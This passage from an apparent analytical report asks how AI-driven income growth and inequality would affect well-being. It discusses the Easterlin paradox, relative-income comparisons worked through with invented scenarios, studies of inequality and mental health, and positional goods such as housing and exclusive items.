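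Half a point per doubling would imply about 140 years, because an extra percentage point of growth takes about 70 years to double income. Easterlin and O'Connor's main estimates are therefore between a seventh and just over a quarter of what the logarithmic relationship predicts. In a defense of the paradox also titled *The Easterlin Paradox*, O'Connor (2026) points out that even their largest estimate implies a wait of about 100 years. But that is faster than the logarithmic relationship predicts, so it is no evidence for the paradox. (It comes from former communist countries, which the main test leaves out.)

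Sacks and colleagues reject the paradox. They argue that if only relative income mattered, people would gain nothing when everyone's income rose together, so the slope over time would be zero. In the World Values Survey, they found an average slope over time of 0.43, at least as steep as the one between people. Life satisfaction also rose with GDP in eight of the nine European countries with long records.

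Japan used to be a leading example of economic growth without rising happiness, but Sacks and colleagues attribute this to changes in the survey. In 1964, the most positive answer changed from generally satisfied, though not "innumerably" so, to "completely satisfied". The share of people choosing the most positive answer fell from 18.3 to 4.4 percent. Satisfaction rose during periods when the wording stayed the same.

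Easterlin and O'Connor reply that their critics confuse business cycles with long-run trends. Happiness falls in recessions and recovers afterward, so a short record that begins in a recession will show income and happiness rising together. They criticize Sacks and colleagues for leaving out the latest available wave of the World Values Survey and for cutting long European records into ten-year segments. Happiness records from many former communist countries have a similar problem, because they begin after the economies had collapsed and cover only the recovery.

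O'Connor adds evidence from poor countries, where the logarithmic relationship predicts the largest gain per dollar. Nigeria's GDP per person grew more than fivefold between 1990 and 2012, yet average life satisfaction fell. In India, life satisfaction stagnated despite rapid growth.

The criticism about short records is fair, but Easterlin and O'Connor's own result depends on how many years of data they require. When they include countries with at least 10 years of Gallup data, instead of 12, a significant positive relationship appears, even without the former communist countries. They attribute this to business cycles. Sacks and colleagues also object to findings of no relationship because the data are often too noisy to rule out either a slope of zero or one as steep as the slope found by comparing people.

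The US fits the paradox best, because GDP per person has roughly doubled since 1972 while happiness has slightly declined. Sacks and colleagues suggest that inequality may explain part of this. The log of average income rose by 0.8, but the average of people's log incomes in the happiness survey, which should matter for their well-being, rose by only 0.17. Similarly, from Today to Scenario B, the log of average income rises by 1.12 and the average of log incomes by 0.47. O'Connor also reports research finding that happiness is more likely to rise with growth when inequality is stable or falling and people continue to trust one another.

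The value of AI growth depends heavily on who is right in this dispute. In Scenario A, where everyone's income rises by half, the logarithmic relationship predicts a gain of about 0.3 points of life satisfaction, while Easterlin and O'Connor's main estimates imply a gain of between 0.04 and 0.08. If they are right, doubling the growth rate would matter much less than keeping people employed and maintaining a safety net. They point to China in the 1990s, where GDP grew rapidly but happiness fell as jobs disappeared and the safety net broke down. Happiness recovered after the government began to restore jobs and the safety net.

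Easterlin's main explanation is that people compare their incomes with other people's, which are rising too. A competing explanation is that people have become happier but now rate their happiness by a stricter standard.

### Whether a 7 always means the same thing

The scale has no fixed unit, so inferring η from these scores means assuming that every step represents the same amount of well-being, even when all the scores come from the same time. If the step from 8 to 9 were a greater improvement than the step from 3 to 4, extra income would lose its value more slowly than we would infer from the scores.

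Some evidence supports the assumption that the steps on a well-being scale are equal. *Is It Possible to Raise National Happiness?* (Prati and Senik, 2026) describes an experiment in which people matched ages to five labels running from "young" to "old". Participants divided the lifespan into equal intervals of 15 years, which suggests that people space vague labels evenly without being told to. But age has an objective measure and well-being doesn't, so the experiment can't settle whether people space well-being labels evenly too.

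Comparisons over time also require the scale to keep the same meaning. If the best life people can imagine keeps improving, someone whose life gets better may still give it the same score. Prati and Senik look for such changes by comparing how Americans rated their lives at the time with how they later rated the same period from memory. In 1959, the average score was 6.58. In 1964, people rated their lives of five years earlier at only 5.92, as if they were now judging the same lives more harshly.

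After allowing for errors of memory, Prati and Senik estimate that Americans' satisfaction in 2008 was about 2.5 times its 1959 level if the scale had stretched, or about double if the whole scale had moved upward. Under either assumption, the Easterlin paradox disappears. But they acknowledge that their data can't distinguish between people giving lower scores to the same level of satisfaction and rising expectations leaving people no happier.

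Harrison (2025), in *Scaling the Easterlin Paradox*, used about 650,000 observations, rather than people's memories, to examine how much five events, including bereavement and unemployment, changed Germans' life satisfaction between 1991 and 2022. The average effect shrank by about 35 percent. A stretched scale would produce this result, because each point would cover a larger difference in satisfaction. The effect would also shrink if the events themselves had really changed, for example if losing a job had become less painful. Harrison adjusts for age and for how common each event is, but these adjustments can't rule out every such change.

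There is also evidence against a changing scale. A contributor to *Shifts in subjective well being scales*, an online discussion, cites a German study by Prati and Senik. Participants chose which of nine pictures best showed how their satisfaction had changed over the years, and their choices closely matched what they had reported at the time. This would be surprising if the meaning of the scores had changed much. The forum post *Some evidence that people aren't getting happier over time* proposes testing whether low scores have become weaker predictors of major life decisions, as they should if people are happier than their scores suggest.

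If people's use of the well-being scale changed over time, that would weaken the case for the paradox. It wouldn't weaken comparisons between rich and poor people in the same survey, unless the two groups use the scale differently. The evidence that the same percentage increase in income raises well-being about as much for the rich as for the poor is therefore stronger than the evidence about what growth does for a whole society. If reported well-being stayed flat after an AI boom, that alone wouldn't show whether people's lives had failed to improve or their standards had risen.

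## Whether other people's gains make us worse off

The poorest fifth have a third more income in Scenario C than in Scenario A, but the mean income is more than twice as high, at $272,000 compared with $120,000. If people judge their incomes against other people's, the poorest fifth could lose some or all of the benefit of their extra income.

### A model with comparisons

A simple way to include comparisons is to subtract something for other people's incomes:

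well-being = ln(own income) − β × ln(reference income)

The reference income is the income a person compares their own with, and the comparison weight β sets how much it matters. If β is 0, only a person's own income counts. If β is 1, only the ratio between the two incomes counts, so doubling everyone's income would make no one better off. If β is 0.5, a 10 percent rise in the reference income does about as much harm as a 5 percent cut in one's own.

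Suppose everyone compares their income with the country's mean. For the poorest fifth, moving from A to C raises the logarithm of their own income by 0.29 and the logarithm of the mean by 0.82. They are better off in C only if β is below 0.29 ÷ 0.82, or about 0.35. The table repeats the calculation for each group, with incomes in thousands of dollars.

| | Income in A | Income in C | Rise in ln(own income) | Worse off in C if β is above |
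|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poorest fifth | 30 | 40 | 0.29 | 0.35 |
| Second fifth | 60 | 70 | 0.15 | 0.19 |
| Middle fifth | 90 | 100 | 0.11 | 0.13 |
| Fourth fifth | 135 | 150 | 0.11 | 0.13 |
| Richest fifth | 285 | 1,000 | 1.26 | never, for β up to 1 |

The middle and fourth fifths are the first to become worse off, because their own incomes rise by only 11 percent. Once β passes about 0.13, C is no longer a Pareto improvement on A, even though every group has more money.

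Average well-being stays higher in C than in A until β reaches about 0.47. Between 0.35 and 0.47, four-fifths of the population are worse off in C, and only the richest fifth's very large gain keeps the average above A's. A prioritarian could therefore switch to A at a lower β than a utilitarian would.

Scenario B falls below A at a much lower β, about 0.09. The average of people's log incomes is only 0.06 higher in B than in A, while the log of average income is 0.72 higher, so even a small weight on comparisons with others reverses the ranking.

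Comparing themselves with others can also leave people worse off than they are today. Average well-being falls below today's level in B if β is above about 0.42, and in C if β is above about 0.64. In C, the poorest fifth would be worse off than today if β were above about 0.57, even though their income doubles.

### How the reference group changes the ranking

All these thresholds depend on the mean, which the richest fifth pull up. If people compare themselves with the median instead, their reference income rises by only 11 percent, from $90,000 in A to $100,000 in C. C then has higher average well-being than A for any β up to 1.

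The table shows two other possibilities as well. People might compare themselves only with others in their own fifth, or they might look to the fifth just above them. (In the second case, the richest fifth compare themselves with each other.)

| Reference income | B falls below A if β is above | C falls below A if β is above |
|---|---|---|
| Mean of the whole country | 0.09 | 0.47 |
| Mean of the next fifth up | 0.22 | 0.66 |
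| Mean of one's own fifth | never, for β below 1 | never, for β below 1 |
| Median of the whole country | never, for β up to 1 | never, for β up to 1 |

If people compare themselves only with their own fifth, the formula shrinks everyone's well-being by the same proportion, so the ranking is the same as without comparisons. If they compare themselves with the next fifth up, the fourth fifth are worse off in C than in A once β passes about 0.08, because the people just above them have become far richer. The three poorest fifths are not worse off in C at any β below 1. A β of 0.5 is therefore enough to rank A above C if people compare themselves with the national mean, but not under any of the other three assumptions.

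When people compare their incomes with the median, B looks better because its middle fifth is poorer. The median income is $60,000 in B, a third lower than in A, so everyone else benefits from the comparison. If β is above about 0.63, B ranks above C, although nobody has more money in B than in C. An analyst who picks the median because it ignores the very rich will also reward a scenario for keeping middle incomes low.

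People may also compare themselves by rank. A society divided into five equal-sized groups always has a poorest fifth and a richest fifth, so widening the gap between them doesn't by itself change anyone's rank. If people cared about their rank rather than the size of the gap, C would have all its advantages over A and no offsetting harm from comparisons. If some people did change places, those who moved down would lose status and those who moved up would gain it.

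### Evidence from neighbors and colleagues

In *Neighbors as Negatives*, Luttmer (2005) matched Americans in a national survey to average earnings in their local area. A rise in neighbors' earnings was associated with about the same fall in happiness as an equal cut in a person's own income, which corresponds to a β of roughly 1 with the local area as the reference. The association was stronger among people who often socialized with their neighbors. The survey included two interviews with each person, so Luttmer could check that the pattern didn't just come from unhappy people living in richer areas.

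An experiment at the University of California provides better evidence of cause and effect, though only about work, not life as a whole. In 2008 a newspaper put the salaries of all state employees online. In *Inequality at Work*, Card, Mas and colleagues (2011) emailed a random selection of university employees about the website and surveyed everyone about their jobs a few days later. The email raised the share of people who had used the site from 19 percent to almost 50 percent.

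Among employees who earned less than the median for their department and type of job, satisfaction with work and pay fell by about a tenth of a standard deviation. The share who said they were very likely to look for a new job was 4.3 percentage points higher than in the control group, an increase of a fifth. Most of the effect came from the lowest-paid quarter. Many people who got the email never visited the site, so the effect on those who did was probably larger, perhaps more than three times as large.

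People who earned more than the median were no happier for knowing it. The results suggest that low-paid employees were unhappy to learn that their coworkers earned more, though Card and colleagues had considered that they might welcome the news as a sign that their own pay would rise. The results also suggest that an employee's rank in the department matters more than the size of the pay gap, which weakens the case for using the formula above to rank A and C.

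Perez-Truglia (2020), in *The Effects of Income Transparency on Well-Being*, studied Norway, where tax records became easy to search online in 2001 and anyone could look up what a neighbor or cousin earned. He used surveys from 1985 to 2013 and compared people who had better and worse internet access. He found that the change widened the happiness gap between richer and poorer people by 29 percent and the gap in life satisfaction by 21 percent.

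The Norwegian result is hard to explain if people care only about what their own money buys, since a searchable register doesn't change anyone's income. But it doesn't imply that average happiness fell, because the happiness gap between richer and poorer people would have widened just as much if richer people had gained all the happiness that poorer people lost.

Neither result gives a value of β directly, because both come from a change in what people knew about others' incomes, not in the incomes themselves. International comparisons are more useful for estimating β. If people compared themselves with the national mean, the slope of life satisfaction against income would be (1 − β) times as steep between countries as within them, because people in a rich country would also have a higher reference income. Sacks and colleagues found almost the same slope for both, which implies a β close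 to 0.

People may also compare themselves with foreigners, in which case that test would miss part of the effect. If comparisons explained all of the weak long-run relationship between growth and happiness behind the Easterlin paradox, β would be between about 0.7 and 0.9. These estimates cover almost the whole scale, and every threshold for the national mean falls within their range.

### When other people's gains help

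The economist Albert Hirschman described a driver stuck in a tunnel who sees the next lane start to move. At first the driver feels better, because the jam seems to be clearing, but gets angry if their own lane stays stuck. In his 1973 essay *The Changing Tolerance for Income Inequality*, Hirschman used this to explain why people in a growing economy may accept widening inequality for years and then turn against it.

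Clark, Kristensen and Westergård-Nielsen (2009), in *Job Satisfaction and Co-worker Wages*, found this kind of hope in Danish workplaces. Employees were more satisfied when their colleagues earned more, apparently because they took that pay as a sign of what they could earn later. Card and colleagues looked for this reaction in California and didn't find it. Colleagues' pay probably encourages people who expect to be promoted and discourages those who don't.

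Seeing others get rich in an AI boom could make people more or less hopeful about their own prospects. A nurse who sees engineers getting rich could decide to retrain, or could hope that demand for her own work will rise too. A translator who sees the owners of translation software getting rich learns that her own prospects have worsened. The Danish result therefore gives little reassurance about scenarios in which most new income goes to capital owners, unless others can realistically expect to own some capital.

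Neighbors' spending can also raise a person's income. In Kenya, the charity GiveDirectly gave about $1,000 to each of more than 10,500 poor households, in villages chosen at random. *General Equilibrium Effects of Cash Transfers* (Egger, Haushofer and colleagues, 2022) found that households that received nothing were spending 13 percent more a year and a half after the transfers began, about the same increase as among recipients. The recipients had spent their money at local shops and mills, whose owners and workers then earned more. Prices rose by only 0.1 percent on average.

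Other effects on the households left out were positive or too small to detect. Egger and colleagues mention one possible exception, a slight rise in asset inequality within villages, which could lower the well-being of people who care about their relative standing.

Evidence from other transfers in Kenya is less encouraging. An earlier study by Haushofer, Reisinger and Shapiro found that neighbors of recipients became less satisfied with their lives, but not less happy from day to day, nor more stressed or depressed. In *Cash Transfers and Social Preferences of Children*, Haushofer, Larreboure and colleagues revisited households three years after a program gave $1,076 to randomly selected families. They found some evidence of lower psychological well-being among neighboring adults and children, though the program no longer had any measurable economic effect.

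If the extra money had made no lasting difference, the neighbors can't have been reacting to a current income gap. They may have resented losing what was in effect a lottery for a year of help. But people don't always resent a neighbor's win. Card and colleagues cite research on a real lottery in the Netherlands, which found that people were no less happy after their neighbors won.

*Local Neighbors as Positives, Regional Neighbors as Negatives* (2016) describes four ways other people's income could affect a person: better public services, a higher cost of living, expectations about future income, and a direct reaction such as envy or sympathy. In American survey data, people tend to be better off when others in their ZIP code are richer, but worse off when others in the wider metropolitan area are. A rich neighbor may help pay for a good school nearby, while a rich person across the city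 is less likely to.

The estimates of β therefore combine harm from comparisons with several benefits and costs unrelated to status. In the invented scenarios, each group's income already includes any gains from work or tax revenue generated by rich people's spending. If an estimate of β is low because neighbors benefit from local spending, an analyst who used it here would count that benefit twice.

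### Whether inequality lowers average well-being

Many people think that unequal societies are unhappier. The epidemiologists Richard Wilkinson and Kate Pickett popularized the idea in their book *The Spirit Level*. *The association between income inequality and adult mental health* describes two earlier reviews that gave the idea some support. One combined 12 studies and found a 19 percent higher risk of depression in more unequal populations. The other combined nine studies and found a weak link between inequality and mental health problems in general.

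A much larger meta-analysis, published in *Nature* in November 2025 by the social psychologist Nicolas Sommet and four colleagues, pooled the results of 168 studies with more than 11 million participants. The team asked hundreds of researchers for relevant work, including unpublished results. The paper's title, *No meta-analytical effect of economic inequality on well-being or mental health*, gives the main result.

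Inequality had practically no estimated effect on how happy or satisfied people were on average. People in more unequal places at first seemed to have worse mental health, according to the researchers' summary, quoted on the economics blog Conversable Economist. But small studies with large effects were overrepresented, and correcting for this shrank the link to almost nothing. An analysis of Gallup data on about two million people gave similar results.

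There were exceptions. Greater inequality was associated with worse mental health in studies with lower average incomes. It was also associated with lower well-being where inflation was high, and with slightly higher well-being where inflation was low. Sommet and colleagues conclude that inequality amplifies other problems, such as poverty, but doesn't cause unhappiness by itself.

LIVES Centre, the Swiss research center where Sommet works, reports in *A meta-analysis challenges the link between economic inequality and mental health* (2026) that about 80 percent of the studies had a high risk of bias. Pooling studies doesn't remove a flaw that most of them share. However, the average effect on well-being was no different in the better studies, and *The effects of U.S. county and state income inequality on self-reported happiness* (Sommet and Elliot, 2022) had already found effects equivalent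 to zero using American data. Sommet also told LIVES Centre that *The Spirit Level* had "totally convinced" him before he examined the evidence, so he was not looking for this result.

Even a true average effect of zero wouldn't show that β is zero, because the studies test whether the spread of incomes makes people unhappy, while β measures the effect of a higher reference income. Suppose a nurse earns $60,000 in a town where the mean income is $80,000. The formula gives her the same well-being whether nearly everyone else earns about $80,000 or a few millionaires pull the mean up. A study that compares people with equal incomes, in towns with equal means but different Gini coefficients, would therefore find no effect of inequality even if β were 1.

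If people care about rank, comparisons with others could matter a great deal without affecting average life satisfaction. *Inequality and social rank*, by Quispe-Torreblanca, Brown and colleagues, finds that a 10 percent rise in income adds more than twice as much to life satisfaction in a country with low inequality as in one with high inequality. Rank may explain this, because a 10 percent raise takes a person past more people where incomes are close together. Inequality would then change who benefits from extra income, which a population average can hide.

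People may also react to the inequality they perceive, and many have only a vague idea of the real figures. *Mind the gap*, a study of 71 countries by Sánchez-Rodríguez, Górski and colleagues, found that perceived inequality predicted people's well-being better than measured inequality did. But unhappy people may be quicker to see their society as unequal, so the causation could run the other way. John (2025) tested whether perceived inequality affects well-being by changing how much inequality 302 participants perceived, and found only partial support for an effect.

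The meta-analysis is still strong evidence against the claim that a more unequal society is necessarily unhappier. Someone who ranks A above C only because they expect a wider gap to make the average person miserable should be less confident. But the evidence comes from existing societies, none of them much more unequal than B or C, so we can't infer much from it about the far more unequal future that Trammell and Patel describe.

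Sommet concludes that governments concerned about mental health should concentrate on lifting people out of poverty and worry less about the gap. This favors C over A, since the lowest incomes are higher in C. It is less helpful for judging B, where the second-poorest fifth have less than in A and might also struggle to make ends meet.

### Whether people would compare themselves with AI billionaires

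In the California experiment, 87 percent of the people who visited the salary website because of the email looked up colleagues in their own department. Only about a quarter looked up people on other campuses or the university's best-known employees. If people mostly compare themselves with those around them, the fortunes of AI founders might hardly affect anyone outside their own circle.

Xu, Metsälampi and colleagues (2025), in *Which Reference Groups Matter and How?*, tested this directly in Finland. They invited 20,000 people aged 35 to 45 to a survey, and about 6,600 took part. Participants first guessed where they ranked by income among people of the same age, education, occupation or municipality, and in the whole country. The researchers then told most of them their true rank in one of these groups.

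Participants' satisfaction with their incomes changed when they learned that they ranked higher or lower within a narrow group than they had thought, most consistently when the group was people with the same education. Learning their national rank had only a small effect, which was not statistically significant. The effects on satisfaction with life as a whole were weaker and less certain, even for narrow groups. When participants could choose which rank to see, most were more curious about their rank within their occupation than about their national rank.

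The Finnish results suggest that the national mean is a poor choice of reference, which also casts doubt on the lowest thresholds for β. But Xu and colleagues conclude that studies using only national comparisons may underestimate how much status matters. An AI boom could affect people through comparisons within narrow groups, for example if some accountants owned shares in AI companies and others lost their jobs. The invented scenarios, with their five equal groups, leave out this kind of inequality.

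The richest fifth in C average $1 million a year, and the rest of the population would also know many of them as former classmates, relatives or customers. If the same total income went to one person in a thousand, the mean would be just as high and the formula would give the other groups the same loss, but far fewer people would meet anyone that rich.

Social media might lead people to compare themselves more with rich people outside their own circles. Xu and colleagues mention reasons to think it has made comparisons more important for happiness, and the economists Garance Genicot and Debraj Ray argue that people form their aspirations from lives that are "on display". Seeing a billionaire's yacht every day may still hurt less than hearing about a colleague's raise, because few people think they could have owned the yacht.

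Even a little attention to the national mean could matter. Suppose people give it a tenth of the weight in their comparisons and give the rest to their own fifth. Average well-being would then be higher in C than in A if β were below about 0.9, and the poorest fifth would be better off in C if β were below about 0.84. But the middle and fourth fifths would be worse off in C if β were above about 0.6. Under this assumption, a utilitarian would be right to prefer C at most plausible values of β, though possibly against the interests of those two groups.

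### Whether envy should count

Even if comparisons do make people in C unhappy, some philosophers and economists would leave this unhappiness out of the ranking. The economist John Harsanyi, a utilitarian, argued in his 1977 essay *Morality and the Theory of Rational Behaviour* that society should ignore antisocial preferences, in which he included envy, sadism, resentment and malice. He thought that utilitarians care about satisfying other people's preferences out of goodwill, which gives them no reason to help one person act on ill will toward another.

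Counting envy can have the disturbing result that destroying rich people's income raises average well-being. Suppose each person in the richest fifth in Scenario C lost $715,000, leaving them with $285,000, as in A, and nobody else got the money. This would raise average well-being if people compared themselves with the national mean and β were above about 0.34. A government that took the formula literally would then have a reason to destroy the income even if it couldn't give it to the poor.

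Prejudice is a harder case. Members of a majority might be upset when a minority they look down on starts to catch up with them. Their distress may be real and widespread, but hardly anyone thinks it is a reason to keep the minority poor. Harsanyi can explain why it doesn't count, but someone who counts all unhappiness equally has to give it some weight and hope that the minority's gains outweigh it.

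The opposing view is that low status hurts even people who wish nobody any harm. Adam Smith observed in *The Wealth of Nations* that a day laborer of his time would be ashamed to appear in public without a linen shirt, although the Greeks and Romans had lived comfortably without linen. The laborer needs the shirt because others will take its absence as a sign of disgrace, not because he envies theirs. When everyone else can afford more, he has to spend more to be respectable.

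A parent in C might have the same problem if her child's classmates all took private lessons, or if employers and landlords treated people with ordinary incomes as failures. She would lose respect and opportunities, and a social welfare function that left out this loss would overstate how well off she was. Harsanyi's principle doesn't justify ignoring this loss, because her wish to be treated as an equal isn't hostile to anyone.

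John Rawls took a position between these two. The people behind his veil of ignorance are not envious when they choose principles of justice. But in *A Theory of Justice* (1971) he held that inequality can be so great that it damages people's self-respect, and that their envy is then excusable. On this view, society has a duty not to create such gaps, and telling people to stop being envious is not enough.

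Resentment can also be a complaint about injustice, and treating it only as a loss of well-being would miss that complaint. A translator might be angry that a company trained its AI on her work without paying her and then took her customers. Whether she has a claim to compensation depends on whether the company treated her unjustly, not on how upset she is.

Surveys don't separate these cases. When a Californian employee became less satisfied after seeing a colleague's salary, the cause might have been envy, shame or a justified belief that the department had treated her unfairly. Anyone who follows Harsanyi in excluding envy therefore can't set β to zero, because that would also remove the harm from shame and social exclusion, and can't use the full estimate, because it may include envy. Without evidence on how much of the effect comes from each cause, any value between zero and the full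 estimate is defensible.

This uncertainty matters little for Scenario B. If people compare themselves with the national mean and β is 1, Scenario A has higher average well-being than B even if only a tenth of the effect of comparisons counts as genuine harm. For A to beat Scenario C on the same measure, almost half of the effect would have to count.

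## Goods that growth cannot make more plentiful

A person who never thinks about other people's incomes can still lose when those incomes rise. If richer people want the same apartments she does, her rent goes up and her extra income buys less.

*Social Limits to Growth* (1976), by the economist Fred Hirsch, distinguishes the material economy from the positional economy. The material economy contains whatever rising productivity can keep multiplying, such as clothes, phones and, in an AI boom, probably legal advice. The positional economy contains things that stay scarce however productive a country becomes. Nature limits the supply of some positional goods, such as land by the sea. Others lose their value when too many people have them, which Hirsch compared to a crowd in which everyone stands on tiptoe and nobody sees any better. A suburb stops being quiet when everyone moves there, and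 a degree is less help in getting a job when every applicant has one.

### Spending races

People who compete for a fixed number of places can also waste money competing. In *Luxury Fever* (1999) and later books, the economist Robert Frank compares this to an arms race. Suppose 500 children apply for 100 places at a selective school. If one family spends $2,000 on tutoring, its child has a better chance of getting in. If all 500 families do the same, they spend $1 million in total and the school still admits 100 children, perhaps the same ones. The tutoring is a complete waste only if the children learn nothing useful from it.

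A parent who envies no one and just wants a good education for her child still has to keep up with other families if the school admits students by test scores, so Harsanyi's argument for ignoring envy doesn't apply to her. Frank proposes a progressive tax on consumption, which would reduce what families spend on competing without changing who is ahead.

### Why a fixed supply works like a comparison

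Suppose everyone spends a share s of their income on a good in fixed supply, say land, and the rest on ordinary goods whose price doesn't change. If there are n people with a mean income of m, they spend s × n × m on land in total. That money has to buy exactly the amount of land available, H, so the price of a unit is:

p = s × n × m ÷ H

If mean income doubles, the price doubles. A person with income y spends s × y on land and gets:

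s × y ÷ p = (H ÷ n) × (y ÷ m)

Here H ÷ n is an equal portion of the land. Someone with half the mean income gets half that much, however rich the country is, so growth that raises every income by the same percentage gives nobody more land.

People who always divide their spending in this way behave as if their well-being were (1 − s) × ln(ordinary goods) + s × ln(land). The amount of ordinary goods they buy is proportional to y, and the amount of land to y ÷ m. Substituting these in and leaving out the constants gives:

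well-being = ln(own income) − s × ln(mean income)

This is the earlier formula for comparisons with the national mean, with s in place of β, so the thresholds are the same. The poorest fifth are worse off in Scenario C than in Scenario A if s is above about 0.35, and the middle and fourth fifths are worse off if s is above about 0.13.

The table shows the poorest fifth's income in each scenario, in thousands of dollars at Scenario A's prices. The invented incomes are assumed to be already adjusted for changes in the price of ordinary goods, but not of land.

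| Share spent on land (s) | Scenario A | Scenario B | Scenario C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30.0 | 35.0 | 40.0 |
| 0.1 | 30.0 | 32.6 | 36.9 |
| 0.2 | 30.0 | 30.3 | 34.0 |
| 0.3 | 30.0 | 28.2 | 31.3 |
| 0.4 | 30.0 | 26.3 | 28.8 |

B's higher floor disappears once s passes about 0.21. Maximin, which ranked B above A before, then ranks A first.

A household's s is lower than the share of its income spent on rent, because rent also pays for the building. If rent takes 30 percent of income and land accounts for 40 percent of the rent, s is 0.12. Tutoring, house prices near good schools and other costs of competing for scarce places would raise s.

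If people also compare their incomes with the national mean, the two effects add. A β of 0.2 and an s of 0.16 are together enough to cancel the poorest fifth's gain in C. But some estimates of β come from people with rich neighbors and may already reflect higher rents, so adding s could count the same harm twice.

### Separate markets and growing supply

The formula assumes that rich and poor people bid for the same land. Suppose instead that the richest fifth buy only beachfront, and everyone else buys ordinary land. The price of ordinary land depends on the mean income of the other four fifths, which is only 14 percent higher in C than in A. The poorest fifth are better off in C than in A at any value of s. In B, the poorest fifth have more money than in A and also pay less for land, because the people just above them are poorer and the mean income of the four groups is 27 percent lower.

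Separate markets also make the richest fifth's gains less valuable. When rich people bid against each other for the same beaches, much of their extra money only raises the price. If well-being rises with the logarithm of income and only the richest fifth buy scarce goods, B's lead over A in average well-being disappears once they spend more than about a quarter of their income on those goods.

Rich people may also buy the same good as everyone else but spend a smaller share of their income on it. *Housing Demand, Cost-of-Living Inequality, and the Affordability Crisis* (Albouy, Ehrlich and Liu) finds that demand for housing grows more slowly than income. If the richest fifth spent 10 percent of their income on land and everyone else spent 30 percent, land would cost 69 percent more in C than in A, compared with 127 percent more if everyone spent the same share. But the paper also finds that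 people cut back relatively little when housing gets more expensive, so higher rents take up a growing share of a poor household's budget.

The harm is smaller if supply can expand. Suppose a 1 percent rise in the price increases supply by e percent. The effect on well-being then depends on s ÷ (1 + e) instead of s. If e is 1, the poorest fifth would be worse off in C than in A only if they spent more than 70 percent of their income on the good.

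### Whether top incomes raise poor people's rents

*Income Growth and the Distributional Effects of Urban Spatial Sorting* (Couture, Gaubert and colleagues, 2023) models the 100 largest US metropolitan areas between 1990 and 2014, when rich people were moving back into city centers. As rich households' incomes grow, they will pay more to live near restaurants and entertainment. Developers upgrade poor neighborhoods to attract them, which leaves fewer cheap places to live and raises rents throughout the center. But richer residents also pay for better parks and schools, and poor people who own their homes can sell them for more.

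On balance, the growth in top incomes left low-income renters between 0.5 and 1 percent worse off. That loss is small compared with the extra third that the poorest fifth receive in C. But the rich gained much less in those years than they do in the move from A to C, which more than triples their incomes. The estimate also covers only changes within cities.

Määttänen and Terviö (2013), in *Income Distribution and Housing Prices*, found a different pattern in six US metropolitan areas between 1998 and 2007. They compared actual income growth with a scenario in which everyone's income grew at the average rate. Unequal growth lowered average house prices by up to 10 percent, and raised prices only in the most expensive tenth of the market.

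In their model, the price of a house depends on how much more people will pay for it than for the next best one. Millionaires competing for the best houses push up prices at the top, but they don't bid for the worst houses. Price changes can therefore spread up the market but not down.

The two models differ on whether rich people can take land from poor people. Määttänen and Terviö assume a fixed stock of homes, so a cheap house stays cheap however much the rich have to spend. In the model of Couture and his coauthors, a developer can turn a cheap neighborhood into an expensive one. A fixed stock is a reasonable assumption over a few years, but much less reasonable over the thirty years of growth in the invented scenarios.

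Poor households can also end up with less living space without paying more rent. Matlack and Vigdor (2006), in *Do Rising Tides Lift All Prices?*, used US census data from 1970 to 2000 to study renters who had not finished high school. In cities with few empty homes, these renters got less space when other people's incomes rose, while their spending on housing hardly changed. The formula predicts this too, because people who spend a constant share of their income on land get less land when its price rises. In cities with plenty of empty homes, other people's gains may have helped these renters.

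Buchholz, Kemeny and colleagues report in *Inequality, not regulation, drives America's housing affordability crisis* (2026) that housing costs have risen almost exactly in line with average income since the 1960s, even in San Francisco. Over much of that time, the wages of workers without a college education stagnated. On this account, housing has become unaffordable for many people because average income has risen faster than theirs, much as in the formula. But American homes have also become larger since 1970, so some of the extra cost is for more space.

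Buchholz and his coauthors doubt that building more housing would help quickly. In San Jose, rent for a typical one-bedroom apartment was about 74 percent of the typical wage of a full-time worker without a college education. In their simulation, if the city's housing stock grew by 1.5 percent a year, about twice as fast as it did between 2000 and 2020, that rent would take 22 years to fall to 30 percent of the wage on optimistic assumptions and 150 years on pessimistic ones.

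Better Cities Project's *Inequality matters in housing—but supply still sets the price* replies that local land-use rules determine whether extra demand leads to new homes or just higher prices. Both sides can be partly right, since rich bidders raise demand and zoning can limit how much housing gets built in response. However, Buchholz and his coauthors cite several studies in which prices respond to demand about equally in strictly and loosely regulated cities. If those studies are right, relaxing the rules would protect poor renters less than the formula suggests.

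### Whether people spend more to keep up

In *Expenditure Cascades* (2014), Frank and two coauthors argue that when the richest people build bigger houses, they change what the people just below them consider normal, so those people spend more too, and so on down the income scale. In the 100 most populous US counties, bankruptcies, divorces and long commutes increased most where inequality grew fastest. This is consistent with a cascade, but other changes in those counties could also explain it.

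*Trickle-Down Consumption* (Marianne Bertrand and Adair Morse, 2016) compares US states and years in which top incomes grew at different rates. It estimates that middle-income households would have saved between 2.6 and 3.2 percent more by the mid-2000s if top incomes had grown only as fast as the median since the early 1980s. Such an effect could do more damage in an AI boom, because people who save little will own little of the capital that earns most of the new income.

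Lotteries give better evidence of cause and effect. The Dutch Postcode Lottery picks a postal code at random and gives cash and a new BMW to people there who bought tickets. Peter Kuhn and colleagues (2011) found that people who hadn't entered spent more on cars if they lived next door to a winner. In Canada, Sumit Agarwal and two coauthors (2020) found that larger lottery wins led to more borrowing and bankruptcies among winners' neighbors.

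People who spend more aren't necessarily worse off. A neighbor might buy a car because he has seen a good one next door, and the Dutch lottery didn't make winners' neighbors any less happy. The Canadian bankruptcies are stronger evidence of harm.

### What AI might leave scarce

If AI makes most products cheap, people will have more money for whatever stays expensive. In *What will be scarce?*, Imas expects them to spend much of it on goods and services they value because a human provides them, or because others can't have them. He compares this to what happened with food. As food became cheap, people spent their growing incomes on other things, and the share of American workers employed in farming fell from about 40 percent in 1900 to less than 2 percent now.

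His evidence on exclusivity comes from experiments he ran with the economist Kristof Madarász. In *Superiority-Seeking and the Preference for Exclusion*, Imas and Madarász (2023) asked 118 people how much they would pay for a custom T-shirt. In some sessions, a die roll determined which participants couldn't buy one. The median bid was $2.50 when everyone could buy the shirt and $5 when some people couldn't.

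In another experiment, 100 people bid online for an art print. The median bid rose from $4 to $6 when 40 of them, chosen at random, would be unable to buy it. (Imas's essay says the bid nearly doubled, but it rose by 50 percent.) A further experiment suggests why. Participants who learned that the others wanted the print at least as much as they did bid more as the number of people who might miss out increased, but this number made no significant difference when they learned that the others wanted it less.

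This kind of value depends on other people going without, so growth can't supply it to everyone. AI may also be bad at producing it. In later work with Graelin Mandel, Imas found that being the only copy added 44 percent to the value of a human-made artwork, but 21 percent to the value of an AI-made one. People apparently assumed that an AI could always make another. The experiments on exclusion involved cheap items and small budgets, though, so they can't show what share of national income people would spend on exclusivity.

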